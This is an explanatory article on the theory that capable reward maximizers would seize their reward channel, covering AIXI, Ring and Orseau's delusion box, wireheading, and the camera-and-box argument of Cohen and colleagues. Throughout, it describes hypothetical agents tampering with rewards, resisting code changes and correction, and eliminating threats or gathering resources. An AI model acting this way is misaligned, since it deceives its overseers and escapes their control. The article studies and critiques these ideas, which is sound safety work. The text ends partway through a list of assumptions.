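# The argument that sufficiently capable reward maximizers would seize control of their reward

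## Reward, the channel that delivers it, and the argument in outline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, designers steer a program with a number called the reward. The program receives a reward after it acts and shifts its behavior toward whatever brings higher rewards. Since the early 2000s, several theorists have argued that this method fails once the program is capable enough. A program that acts to maximize its total reward could get more by taking over the machinery that produces the number than by doing the work its designers intended, and it would then have a reason to keep people from taking the machinery back. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave the argument its best-known form in a 2022 article, in which the program ends up competing with people for resources.

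### Agents, rewards and horizons

The formal setting has two parts, an agent and an environment, which exchange signals in cycles. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a cycle this way. The agent produces an action. The environment responds with a perception, which consists of an ordinary observation and a reward, and the next cycle begins. The agent's policy is the rule that takes the whole history of actions and perceptions so far and returns the next action. If the agent's lifetime is m cycles, then from cycle k onward it stands to receive

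rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

and since it rarely knows for certain how the environment will respond, it averages this sum over the possible responses, weighting each by its probability. The average is the expected future reward. A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses its actions to make that quantity as large as possible.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels in a depot. A supervisor watches it and types in a score between 0 and 1 every minute. The score appears on a screen, a camera films the screen, and a program reads the digits from the image and sends the number to the robot as its reward. The robot's actions are the movements of its arms and wheels, and its observations are whatever its other sensors register about parcels, shelves and people.

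The horizon is how far into the future an agent counts reward when it chooses an action. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, counts rewards in full up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores later ones. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.6 a minute by sorting, but could spend five minutes rearranging the shelves, earning nothing, and then earn 0.9 a minute. With a horizon of ten minutes it should keep sorting (6.0 against 4.5), but with a horizon of an hour it should rearrange the shelves (49.5 against 36). The two plans tie at fifteen minutes. A myopic agent, meaning one with a very short horizon, will reject any plan like this one that gives up reward now for more later.

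Hutter separates the reward from the rest of what the agent perceives because people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In the mathematics, however, the reward is just another incoming signal, and nothing guarantees that people will control it. The reward channel is everything between a well-sorted parcel and the number in the robot's memory: the supervisor's eyes and judgment, the keyboard, the screen, the lens and the digit-reading program. Interference anywhere along this channel can change the number without moving a parcel.

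For this reason, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The standard framework does not distinguish the two, because it assumes that a designer can attach a reward to each state of the world so that the agent collects the most reward by completing the task. It also places the agent outside its environment. Ring and Orseau call this assumption unrealistic, and it does not hold for the robot, which is in the same building as the screen.

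### AIXI, and why theorists use an ideal agent

Much of the early discussion concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that makes the best possible use of its experience. Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, on the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Each perception eliminates the environments that would have produced something different. To choose an action, AIXI calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring in each remaining environment, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan. It would learn about parcels or screens without being told about them. AIXI can't be built, because no computer could ever finish the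 calculation, but programmers have built simplified relatives. These include MC-AIXI-CTW, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes as a practical approximation with promising results.

Ring and Orseau study agents that cannot exist because, as they explain in a footnote, only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee is useful for discussing the limits of computable agents. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, a later paper on how to make such an agent safe, argues more practically that any analysis of the safety of "future AI" is hand-waving until somebody replaces that informal idea with a well-defined algorithm. One might add that when AIXI does something its designers would hate, the cause must be its goal or the setup, not a lack of intelligence. But a result about AIXI applies to a real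 machine only as far as the machine resembles AIXI in the respects that matter, and we cannot determine from the theory of AIXI how close that resemblance is.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Writers on this subject use three overlapping terms. The broadest is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in any way the designers did not intend. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that turning in circles earns the most reward. Every part of its reward channel works as built, but the designers rewarded the wrong behavior.

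Reward tampering is a kind of reward hacking in which the agent obtains high reward by altering the process that computes or delivers it. Everitt and colleagues exclude tricks like the circling robot's from this category. Their example of tampering comes from *Super Mario*, some versions of which contain a subtle bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score instead of playing the game. They call the example "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent is imaginary.

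They also divide tampering by where it happens. In the depot, rewriting the program that reads the digits would be tampering with the reward function, the device that turns information into a number. Holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera would instead corrupt the input to that device. Frightening the supervisor into typing 1s would count as tampering too, because the supervisor is part of the channel.

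Wireheading is an older name for an agent taking direct control of its own reward signal. The word evokes a wire implanted in the brain. In the early 1950s, James Olds was testing a rat in an open field, using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock. He and Peter Milner, a colleague at McGill University, then used a box in which the animal could work the switch itself. Their paper, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, appeared in December 1954. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts that rats would press a lever continually for nothing more than a brief pulse of current to the septal area, a region deep in the brain.

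Some rats pressed a lever for electrical stimulation to the brain for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, which cites a 1956 article by Olds. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* compares AIXI-like agents to these rats and says that once the rats controlled the input to their reward circuitry, they stopped bothering with indirect ways of stimulating it, such as eating.

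The parallel is incomplete, though, because the experimenters bypassed the ordinary sources of reward with a wire and gave the rats the lever. The rats' behavior is evidence about what an animal does once it controls its reward, but much weaker evidence about whether it would seek that control, let alone defend it.

### Statements before 2011

Hutter's 2000 paper ends with a long discussion of open problems, which does not include an agent interfering with its own reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has a short passage on the subject. The paper is dated 17 January 2003 but cites works published in 2004, so the passage may be somewhat later than that date. Hutter warns that a clever enough agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who train it, and adds that any intelligence superior to ours would pose this problem, not just AIXI. Where there are no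 people to manipulate, and reward serves a survival function, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". Hutter expected AIXI not to do this, because such hacking is unlikely to improve its long-term survival, and he thought most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a much darker view in a message to the SL4 mailing list on 21 January 2005. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (friendly AI), Yudkowsky (2005) considered a proof that a self-improving version of AIXI will always "maximize reward channel". The machine could come to apply that phrase to an internal counter that it can easily increment, instead of the big green button its makers had in mind, and the theorem would still be true. Yudkowsky added that even if everything worked as Hutter specified, AIXI would remake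 its future light cone (all of space and time that its actions can affect) to give the reward channel the best chance of staying at maximum, "with absolutely no other considerations (like human lives) taken into account". AlexMennen (2013), in a LessWrong wiki entry, credits Yudkowsky with having anticipated Ring and Orseau, and cites the SL4 archive for January 2005.

Hutter and Yudkowsky were describing the same agent, AIXI, but they differed on whether controlling its own reward would harm it. Hutter compared this control to a drug that harms its user, so a far-sighted user abstains. In Yudkowsky's account, AIXI faces no such trade-off because its plan includes making itself safe.

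The researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in a 2001 column, and in papers from 2004 and 2008, that AI should value human well-being. In the 2008 version, a machine would learn to recognize "long-term life satisfaction" in people and work to increase it. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* retracts the proposal because the machine would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard calls this one instance of the general problem that Hutter had described on page 239 of a 2005 book. The reward channel in this case runs through the people whose satisfaction the machine measures, rather than through a button or wire that it could seize.

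Each of these early statements contains at most about a paragraph of reasoning. In 2011 Ring and Orseau gave the worry a formal setting with the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) begin from the darker view, reviewing the arguments that agents such as AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in the provision of their own reward.

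### The argument as a chain

In the causal terms of Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward. Nobody has to give the agent such a goal, because it follows from the pursuit of reward and the facts of the agent's situation. The outline below illustrates the argument with the parcel robot, now a far more capable machine.

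1. The agent pursues reward. It chooses its actions to make its expected future reward as large as possible.
2. It comes to model the reward channel. The robot learns that its reward is the number the camera picks up, and it can predict what would happen to that number if something other than the supervisor's score were in front of the lens.
3. Controlling the channel pays more than the task. Honest sorting earns the robot perhaps 0.9 a minute, and a card showing "1" earns it 1.
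4. Keeping control pays. A robot that holds the card in place for years collects more than one that holds it there until the supervisor walks over.
5. Keeping control requires removing threats and gathering resources. The supervisor might take the card down, the company might cut the power, and the camera might wear out. The robot can make each of these less likely by disabling whatever could interfere and by acquiring energy and equipment.
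6. A capable enough agent succeeds, even when people try to stop it.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the argument fails if any step is false. The steps are also different kinds of claim. AIXI pursues reward by definition, but whether a trained system does is an empirical question. Whether the agent comes to model the channel depends on what it can learn from its experience, and the 2022 article concentrates on whether an agent could ever tell reward apart from what the reward stands for. The middle steps compare how much reward different actions bring, so they depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Time spent getting control of the channel may bring no reward, and an agent that looks only a few minutes ahead may never find it worthwhile.

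## Ring and Orseau's results on agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could set its own inputs to anything, and then what it would do if the environment could also change the agent's program. They compared a reward maximizer with three other agents: one that pursues a goal, one that tries to predict its observations, and one that tries to gain knowledge. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker also manipulate their inputs, so the problem is not limited to agents that maximize reward.

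The paper gives "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, with proofs where the authors could supply them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) took the results seriously enough to design an agent around them, but he notes that the arguments look formal without being complete proofs. Most of the arguments are only a few lines long, and some have important gaps.

### The agent and the box

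All four agents choose their actions by the same rule. Write h for the history of everything the agent has observed and done. Like AIXI, the agent keeps every computer program that fits those observations, each with the weight it had at the outset. From the weights it gets ρ(o | ha), the probability that it will observe o if it takes action a after history h. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. A horizon function w determines how heavily the agent, choosing now, counts its utility at each later step. The value of a history, and the value of taking an action after it, are then

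v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

and the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

The two lines refer to each other. The agent values an action by averaging over the observations that might follow. It values each of those outcomes by adding the utility at that step to the value of the best action available next, which it calculates with the averaging line again, and so on until the horizon. Suppose the parcel robot looks two minutes ahead. If it stays at its shelf, it earns 0.3 each minute, for a total of 0.6. If it walks to another shelf, it earns nothing in the first minute. It then finds the shelf either full (probability 0.7), which is worth 1 in the second minute, or empty, in which case it can earn at most 0.2. Walking is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is more than 0.6, so the robot walks.

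This agent is AIXI if its utility is reward and its weights favor short programs as AIXI's do. Hibbard points out that the arguments do not depend on those weights and would work for any ρ. Changing the agent's initial beliefs would therefore not avoid the result unless the change made the agent doubt that it could control its inputs.

Ring and Orseau then split the environment in two. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which produces an observation oᵉ. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent and applies a function d, so the agent receives d(oᵉ) instead. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program that sets d and an act in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. In the depot, the box could be a small programmable computer between the robot's sensors and its processor. Every minute, the robot would send a movement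 to its arms and a program to that computer.

Cheating is easier in this setup than in most real ones. The robot can program the box and move its arms at the same time, and Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot access the program, so no supervisor could catch the robot. A robot that held a card in front of its camera would have to use an arm, and a supervisor could catch it. Ring and Orseau made the assumption for simplicity and to emphasize how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. They treat the box as an abstraction for any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. Everitt and colleagues picture the box as something an agent builds around both itself and its reward function, and they class it as tampering with the function's inputs.

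### How likely the box must be before a reward maximizer uses it

The reward maximizer receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation, and its utility is that reward. If the agent is certain that the delusion box exists, it can earn the maximum reward at every step by programming the box to replace the reward with 1. Its best choice is harder to determine if it is unsure whether the box exists.

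Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects to earn without using the box, in a world that has one. Take the option of using the box first. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 per step. If there is no box, the attempt might go badly, but the reward cannot fall below 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

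Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent gets r. If there is no box, it might do very well, but it cannot get more than 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent must prefer the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of abstaining, that is, once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

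P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 per step honestly will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/1.5, about 0.67. One that expects 0.9 will use it by the time P exceeds 1/1.1, about 0.91. If honest work earned 1 per step, the threshold would be 1, which no probability can exceed, and the agent would gain nothing from using the box.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and the bound is a loose one. It combines the worst possible luck for an agent that tries the box in a world without one with the best possible luck for an agent that abstains there. Suppose instead that trying the box in such a world costs the agent c per step compared with abstaining. It then gains 1 − r with probability P and loses c with probability 1 − P, so it should try the box when

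P > c/(1 − r + c)

Setting c to 1 gives Ring and Orseau's formula. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.5 for the agent that expects 0.9, and from 0.67 to about 0.17 for the agent that expects 0.5. If the extra part of the action does nothing in a world without a box, c is 0 and any probability above zero is enough.

The weak point is the assumption about P. Ring and Orseau note in a footnote that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. They assume that it has already explored its environment and that P is "as high as needed". Yet an agent that maximizes expected reward explores only when exploring seems likely to increase its reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that ideal agents of this kind may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong model of the world.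 The result is therefore conditional. A reward maximizer that has come to believe the box exists will use it, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent comes to believe this, which is the second step of the chain.

Later work reached the same conclusion with simpler setups. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) replace the box with a function that turns the true reward into the observed one, and their reward maximizer tampers when it predicts that doing so will bring full reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. A reward that large makes the incentive clear, but the demonstration gives little evidence about whether an agent would find a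 way to tamper that nobody had built in.

The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Ring and Orseau remark that this safeguard would not stop an agent from using the delusion box. If utility is the reward received, the agent could prove that using the box raises its expected utility.

They also compare the reward maximizer's use of the box with human drug use, and find one large difference. The agent needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can leave the rest of each observation alone and still see the depot and plan. Using the box need not make the agent neglect its surroundings, so the rat at its lever is a poor comparison.

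### Goals and predictions

The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 at the step where it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent tries to reach the goal as soon as possible. It is vulnerable to the box because its utility function depends only on its observations to determine whether the goal has been reached.

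Suppose the goal is an empty loading bay. The test for success needs three observations of an empty bay, and actually clearing the bay takes ten actions. Success after k steps is worth 2⁻ᵏ, so programming the box to show an empty bay is worth at least P × 2⁻³, and clearing the bay is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The goal seeker will therefore use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, if not sooner. In general, the threshold is 2ⁿ⁻ˡ, where n is the number of observations the test needs and l is the number of actions the real task takes, so each extra action halves the threshold. A goal seeker with a long task can therefore turn to the box on much weaker evidence than a reward maximizer needs under Ring and Orseau's bound.

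The prediction seeker gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the weight on the environments that still fit, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned environment q, where ρ(q) is the initial weight of q. If the true environment had an initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, learning it could take about a thousand errors. But the agent needs to learn only that the environment contains a box, which takes fewer errors because the class of environments with a box has more weight than any single member. If the class has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, it takes about twenty errors. Once the agent gives the class more than half of its remaining belief, it programs the box to output something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and never makes a mistake again.

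Both of these agents have to replace what they see with something else, whereas the reward maximizer only has to change one number. Ring and Orseau think these two agents resemble human drug users more closely than the reward maximizer does, because they blind themselves to their environment.

### Why the knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone

The knowledge seeker is close to the opposite of the prediction seeker. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total initial weight of the environments that still fit its history. It does better by eliminating environments, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. (A negative utility breaks the paper's rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to every utility fixes this without changing any choice.) The agent cares only about its utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it is willing to use the steps before then for whatever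 will leave it knowing the most at the end.

The box cannot help with this, because the agent wrote the program and already knows what it will produce. Output from the box fits every environment that contains a box, so no program can reduce the remaining weight below the weight of that whole class. Observations of the inner environment can reduce it further, toward the weight of the one true environment. With the numbers used for the prediction seeker, an agent that uses only the box cannot get the weight below 2⁻²⁰, while observing the inner environment could bring it toward 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

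Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not *consistently* use the box, so it may still try it occasionally. Their argument also concerns an idealized version that forecasts with perfect knowledge of the environment but scores itself by its original weights. They expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn about the environment.

Orseau explained the intuition in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that rewards are easy to fake, but an agent cannot plant new knowledge for itself in the environment because it already knows what it would plant. He suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge is the only non-trivial goal with this property.

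In the same interview, Orseau conceded a serious defect in the 2011 agent, which works only in deterministic environments, where the same action after the same history always brings the same observation. The agent treats noise as information, so it might stare at a detuned television forever, and Orseau granted that one could well call this self-delusion. The paper's argument holds because the box runs a fixed program that the agent wrote. A box with a source of random digits would attract the agent as much as the television does, so the one agent that passed the test could fail a slightly more realistic version of it.

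Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved for a class of horizon functions that the knowledge seeker explores optimally in the long run. But according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), that kind of guarantee covers deterministic environments, and noise distracts an agent of this type. To fix this, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed an agent that values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Static on a screen is unpredictable, but once the agent knows that it is static, watching more of it doesn't change those beliefs. They show that this agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and they report toy experiments in which it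 behaves as expected.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents discussed so far are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. In the companion paper from the same conference, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) ask whether various agents that can modify their own code would do so to their own detriment. The environment can read the code but not change it. Their test is the Simpleton Gambit, described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* as offering the agent a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything afterward except some default action.

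A utility maximizer accepts the offer. If accepting was a mistake, the agent ends up with very little, because it can no longer act. The gambit shows that a reward maximizer does not value its code for its own sake and keeps it intact only when that brings more reward.

In the second half of the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The agent's program now sits in the inner environment, and an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside runs it. Each action gains a third part, the agent's proposal for its own next version. The environment returns an observation, which passes through the box, and the code that will actually run next. The only change to the value calculation is that the agent works out what the returned code would do at the next step, instead of assuming that it will take the best available action. It can therefore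 foresee that a damaged successor would do badly.

For comparison they define a survival agent, whose only task is to preserve its code. Its utility is 1 when its current code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They then argue that the optimal reward maximizer with a box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, given these conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run: the original agent, and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0.
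- The agent can overwrite its reward and still receive everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, in the other part of its observation.
- Both agents already know the true environment and have nothing to learn.
- Both weigh the future with the same horizon function.

Since the horizon functions match, it is enough to show that the utilities match, meaning that the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. If the code is intact, the optimal agent programs the box to output 1 and receives a reward of 1, since any lower reward would be suboptimal. If the code is not intact, the simpleton is running in place of the original code, so the box outputs 0 and the reward is 0.

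Because the box already sets every reward to its maximum, the agent's total reward equals the number of steps it survives, and it can increase that total only by surviving longer. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, an agent that the environment rewrites after step 400 collects 400, while one that prevents the rewriting collects 1,000.

This argument is elegant, but it depends heavily on its conditions, above all the simpleton. Suppose the environment could instead replace the agent with a different program that does nothing in the world and keeps the box at 1. The reward would still be 1 although the original code was gone, so the second direction of the proof would fail. A reward maximizer would lose nothing by that replacement, whereas a survival agent would resist it. The argument also needs the simpleton's reward of 0 to be lower than what the agent can get from the box. If rewards ran from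 −1 to 0 and the simpleton still received 0, the agent could earn no more from the box than from being replaced.

The equivalence is also best read as applying only to actions in the inner environment. A survival agent gains nothing by overwriting its reward with 1s, and Ring and Orseau expect it to avoid interference from the box, except in odd environments that would modify an agent for not using the box. The reward maximizer has to use the box at every step. The two agents can therefore act the same way in the depot while sending different programs to the box.

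Beyond the special case, Ring and Orseau write that real-world reward maximizers with access to a box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that an agent still learning about its environment should do the same in the limit. This is plausible if losing control of its code would mean losing the reward, as is usually imagined for a machine whose owners can switch it off or retrain it. But Ring and Orseau offer the extension as a reasonable assumption and do not prove it.

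A survival agent also doesn't have to be very active. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores the code on the next. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the environment later stopped punishing the action. It may settle into a narrow routine and miss information that would have helped it survive.

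The other agents face a sharper conflict because they can't observe the world while using the box. A goal seeker may need information from the inner environment to survive, and it can't get that information while the box is showing it a fake success. Ring and Orseau see at least two likely outcomes. The agent might pursue its goal honestly, unless that looks too dangerous, or it might first look for a "safe state" in which it can use the box for long enough. They suggest it could reach such a state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment.

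That remark, a single sentence about the goal seeker, is the closest the paper comes to the later, more alarming steps of the chain. It leaves open which of the three methods an agent would prefer, and hiding and negotiating are much less alarming than eliminating threats. The paper also contains no argument that an agent would gather resources to make its position safer, so that step needs support from elsewhere.

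For the prediction seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, one that lets the real observations through. In a complicated world this means a long run of wrong predictions, so the prediction seeker also has reason to protect its code. But protecting its code requires observing the world, which leads to the prediction errors it is designed to avoid. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent will find the box quite appealing.

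The knowledge seeker also protects itself, because it can keep choosing its actions intelligently only if the environment does not rewrite it. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but they argue that it is not simply a survival agent. For example, a closely related agent gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee surprises, so it has to keep dealing with the outside world.

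On this basis, Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best choice for building an artificial general intelligence. They have shown only that the agent does what its design specifies, in the sense that it does not feed itself false inputs. Its design contains nothing about people, and an agent that wants to learn as much as possible and prefers not to be altered could be just as hard to correct as one that wants reward. Hibbard made the more practical objection that knowledge seekers have very specialized utility and horizon functions, and designers will want agents that do other things.

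### Later work on self-modification

Orseau and Ring later dropped other simplifications. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau describes a paper on memory in which the environment can read and alter the agent's record of its own past. Agents appear to have difficulty, in general, noticing such changes. In this setting, an agent that always responds to the same history in the same way cannot always be optimal. AIXI is both deterministic and optimal, but its memory cannot be read or altered by the environment. Orseau and Ring also proposed a framework with no boundary between agent and environment, where the problem is to find the initial arrangement of bits in a computer's memory that would lead to the best expected future.

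In 2016, Everitt and colleagues made the part about self-modification more rigorous by proving theorems about it. In their example, a chess program that is rewarded for winning discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Installing the constant function is therefore optimal, since no plan can score higher than 1 at any step. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function but assumes that its behavior will stay the same whatever it changes, so it is indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how its modified self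 would act. If the chess program were realistic, it would foresee that it would have no reason to win under the constant function, and would leave its own function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent knows what its modifications will do, every modification it makes leaves its later actions optimal by its original function.

Everitt and colleagues say that the realistic way of valuing the future is the one used in Orseau and Ring's companion paper. So any agent that foresees the effects of a change in its goals will tend to resist the change, and the tendency to guard its code does not come from the delusion box. They list this as a drawback, because if designers had specified the original goal wrongly, the agent would resist the correction.

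They are more cautious than the 2011 paper in their claims about survival. They write that, in the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has set its utility to 1 cares only about surviving to enjoy it, and could be hard to stop. But it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open the exact conditions for each outcome. A function that returns 1 for every possible future also returns 1 for a future in which the machine is off, so an agent that counts those steps has no reason to prevent shutdown. An agent whose reward stops when it is shut off does have a reason, as in the case Ring and Orseau described.

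The theorem about realistic agents covers changes to the utility function but not changes to its inputs. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess program might still modify the chessboard software to give high reward without a win, and they cite Ring and Orseau on this possibility. A realistic agent that maximizes reward would keep that goal, which would give it a reason to use the delusion box.

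## Why an agent cannot tell reward from what reward stands for

Ring and Orseau assumed that their reward maximizer had already explored its surroundings and come to believe in the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne tried to fill that gap in their 2022 *AI Magazine* article, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which Cohen and Hutter retold for general readers in The Conversation as *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They argue that a capable agent will notice that it doesn't know what its reward depends on and will run an experiment to find out. The experiment can have only one result, which turns the agent toward its reward channel.

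### The box and the camera

One thought experiment supposes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that the box sets aside the problem that any real report of how well the world is going might be wrong, which could cause trouble of its own. The box's number is correct by assumption, so if things still go badly, bad measurement isn't the cause.

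The number still has to reach the agent, so the designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits from the image and sends them to the agent as its reward. This is the same as the parcel robot's reward channel, except that the box's screen is always right. The agent also has to learn how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a program for the real world the way a programmer can give a chess engine the rules of chess.

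One of the interviewers asked why the designers couldn't tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen saw no clear way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions, but did not call it impossible. This part of the interview is dated, since language models now routinely act on written instructions. But developers train those models partly on scores, and a score has to reach the training program by some physical route, as the number on the box does.

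After a month at one reward a minute, the agent has 43,200 rewards on record. At least two hypotheses explain all of them:

- The distal model, written μdist, is that the reward equals the number the box displays.
- The proximal model, written μprox, is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Proximal" means close to the agent's own computation, and "distal" means far from it. Cohen took the words from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind, which is roughly the question of how a thought can be about a distant object rather than about the light or sound that carries information about it.

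In every ordinary minute the camera sees what the box displays, so both models predict every reward correctly. Evidence can change the relative weight of two hypotheses only where their predictions differ. An agent that starts out thinking the distal model is a hundred times as likely will therefore still think so after 43,200 rewards, or 43 million. A smarter agent would do no better with the same record, because the record contains no evidence that favors either model.

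*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* had already described a version of this ambiguity. An agent might suppose that its reward is whatever the human operator gives, or whatever the computer has stored, and both hypotheses would be accurate if nobody had ever tampered with the computer's memory. The paper also gives a definition that makes the difference exact. A world-model, a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards, *models* a feature of the real world if its predicted rewards match that feature's values for every possible sequence of actions, including actions the agent has never taken. Maximizing reward according to the world-model is then the same as maximizing the feature. μdist and μprox agree about the agent's whole past but disagree about what would happen if something came between the box and the camera.

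An agent convinced of the distal model would be good to have in this setup, since it could raise its reward only by improving the world. Cohen acknowledges, though, that it might seek power to make sure of the improvement. He thinks earlier arguments about AI risk left out the fact that both models are viable.

These two models are examples from a longer list. Another possible model is that reward equals the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the digits. The problem also arises without the box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* uses an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent could test whether reward comes from smiling people or from the state of the sensor by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

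### What a sheet of paper settles

To test whether its reward equals the number on the box (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model), the agent needs the two numbers to differ. Cohen and Hutter suggest putting a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.5 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.5 and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads the paper, and the agent receives 1. This result contradicts the distal model, so from then on the agent works to maximize the number the camera sees.

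The test could only have favored the proximal model, because the number on the box can reach the agent only through the camera. With any physical reward channel, the agent receives only the channel's output, whatever the designers meant to reward. Any difference between the channel's input and output is therefore evidence against the model that treats the input as the reward. Cohen considers both models equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel.

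A person might discount the number on the paper, just as someone who holds a lighter under a thermostat's sensor concludes that the reading is wrong, not that the house is hot. The agent could try to do the same by amending the distal model to "the reward is the number on the box, except when something blocks the view". But the amended model still has to predict what the agent will receive while the view is blocked, and the correct prediction is the number on the paper. The agent would therefore choose the same action under this model as under the proximal one, which is to hold up a 1. To discount the number on the paper, the agent would have to treat the number it receives as evidence about a true reward that it never sees, and then it would no longer be maximizing the reward it receives.

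Allowing for glitches only delays the result. Suppose the agent initially gives the proximal model a probability of 0.001, and its distal model allows for a stray reading of 1 once in a thousand minutes. After one minute with the paper in place, the two models are about equally likely. After a second minute, the proximal model has a probability of about 0.999.

### When a test is worth its cost

All this concerns what the agent would learn from the test. To show that it would run one, Cohen and colleagues rely on four assumptions, which in the interview come to roughly this:

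1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks out information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out regarding the proximal model as vastly less plausible than the distal one.
4. It can find an experiment that costs little.

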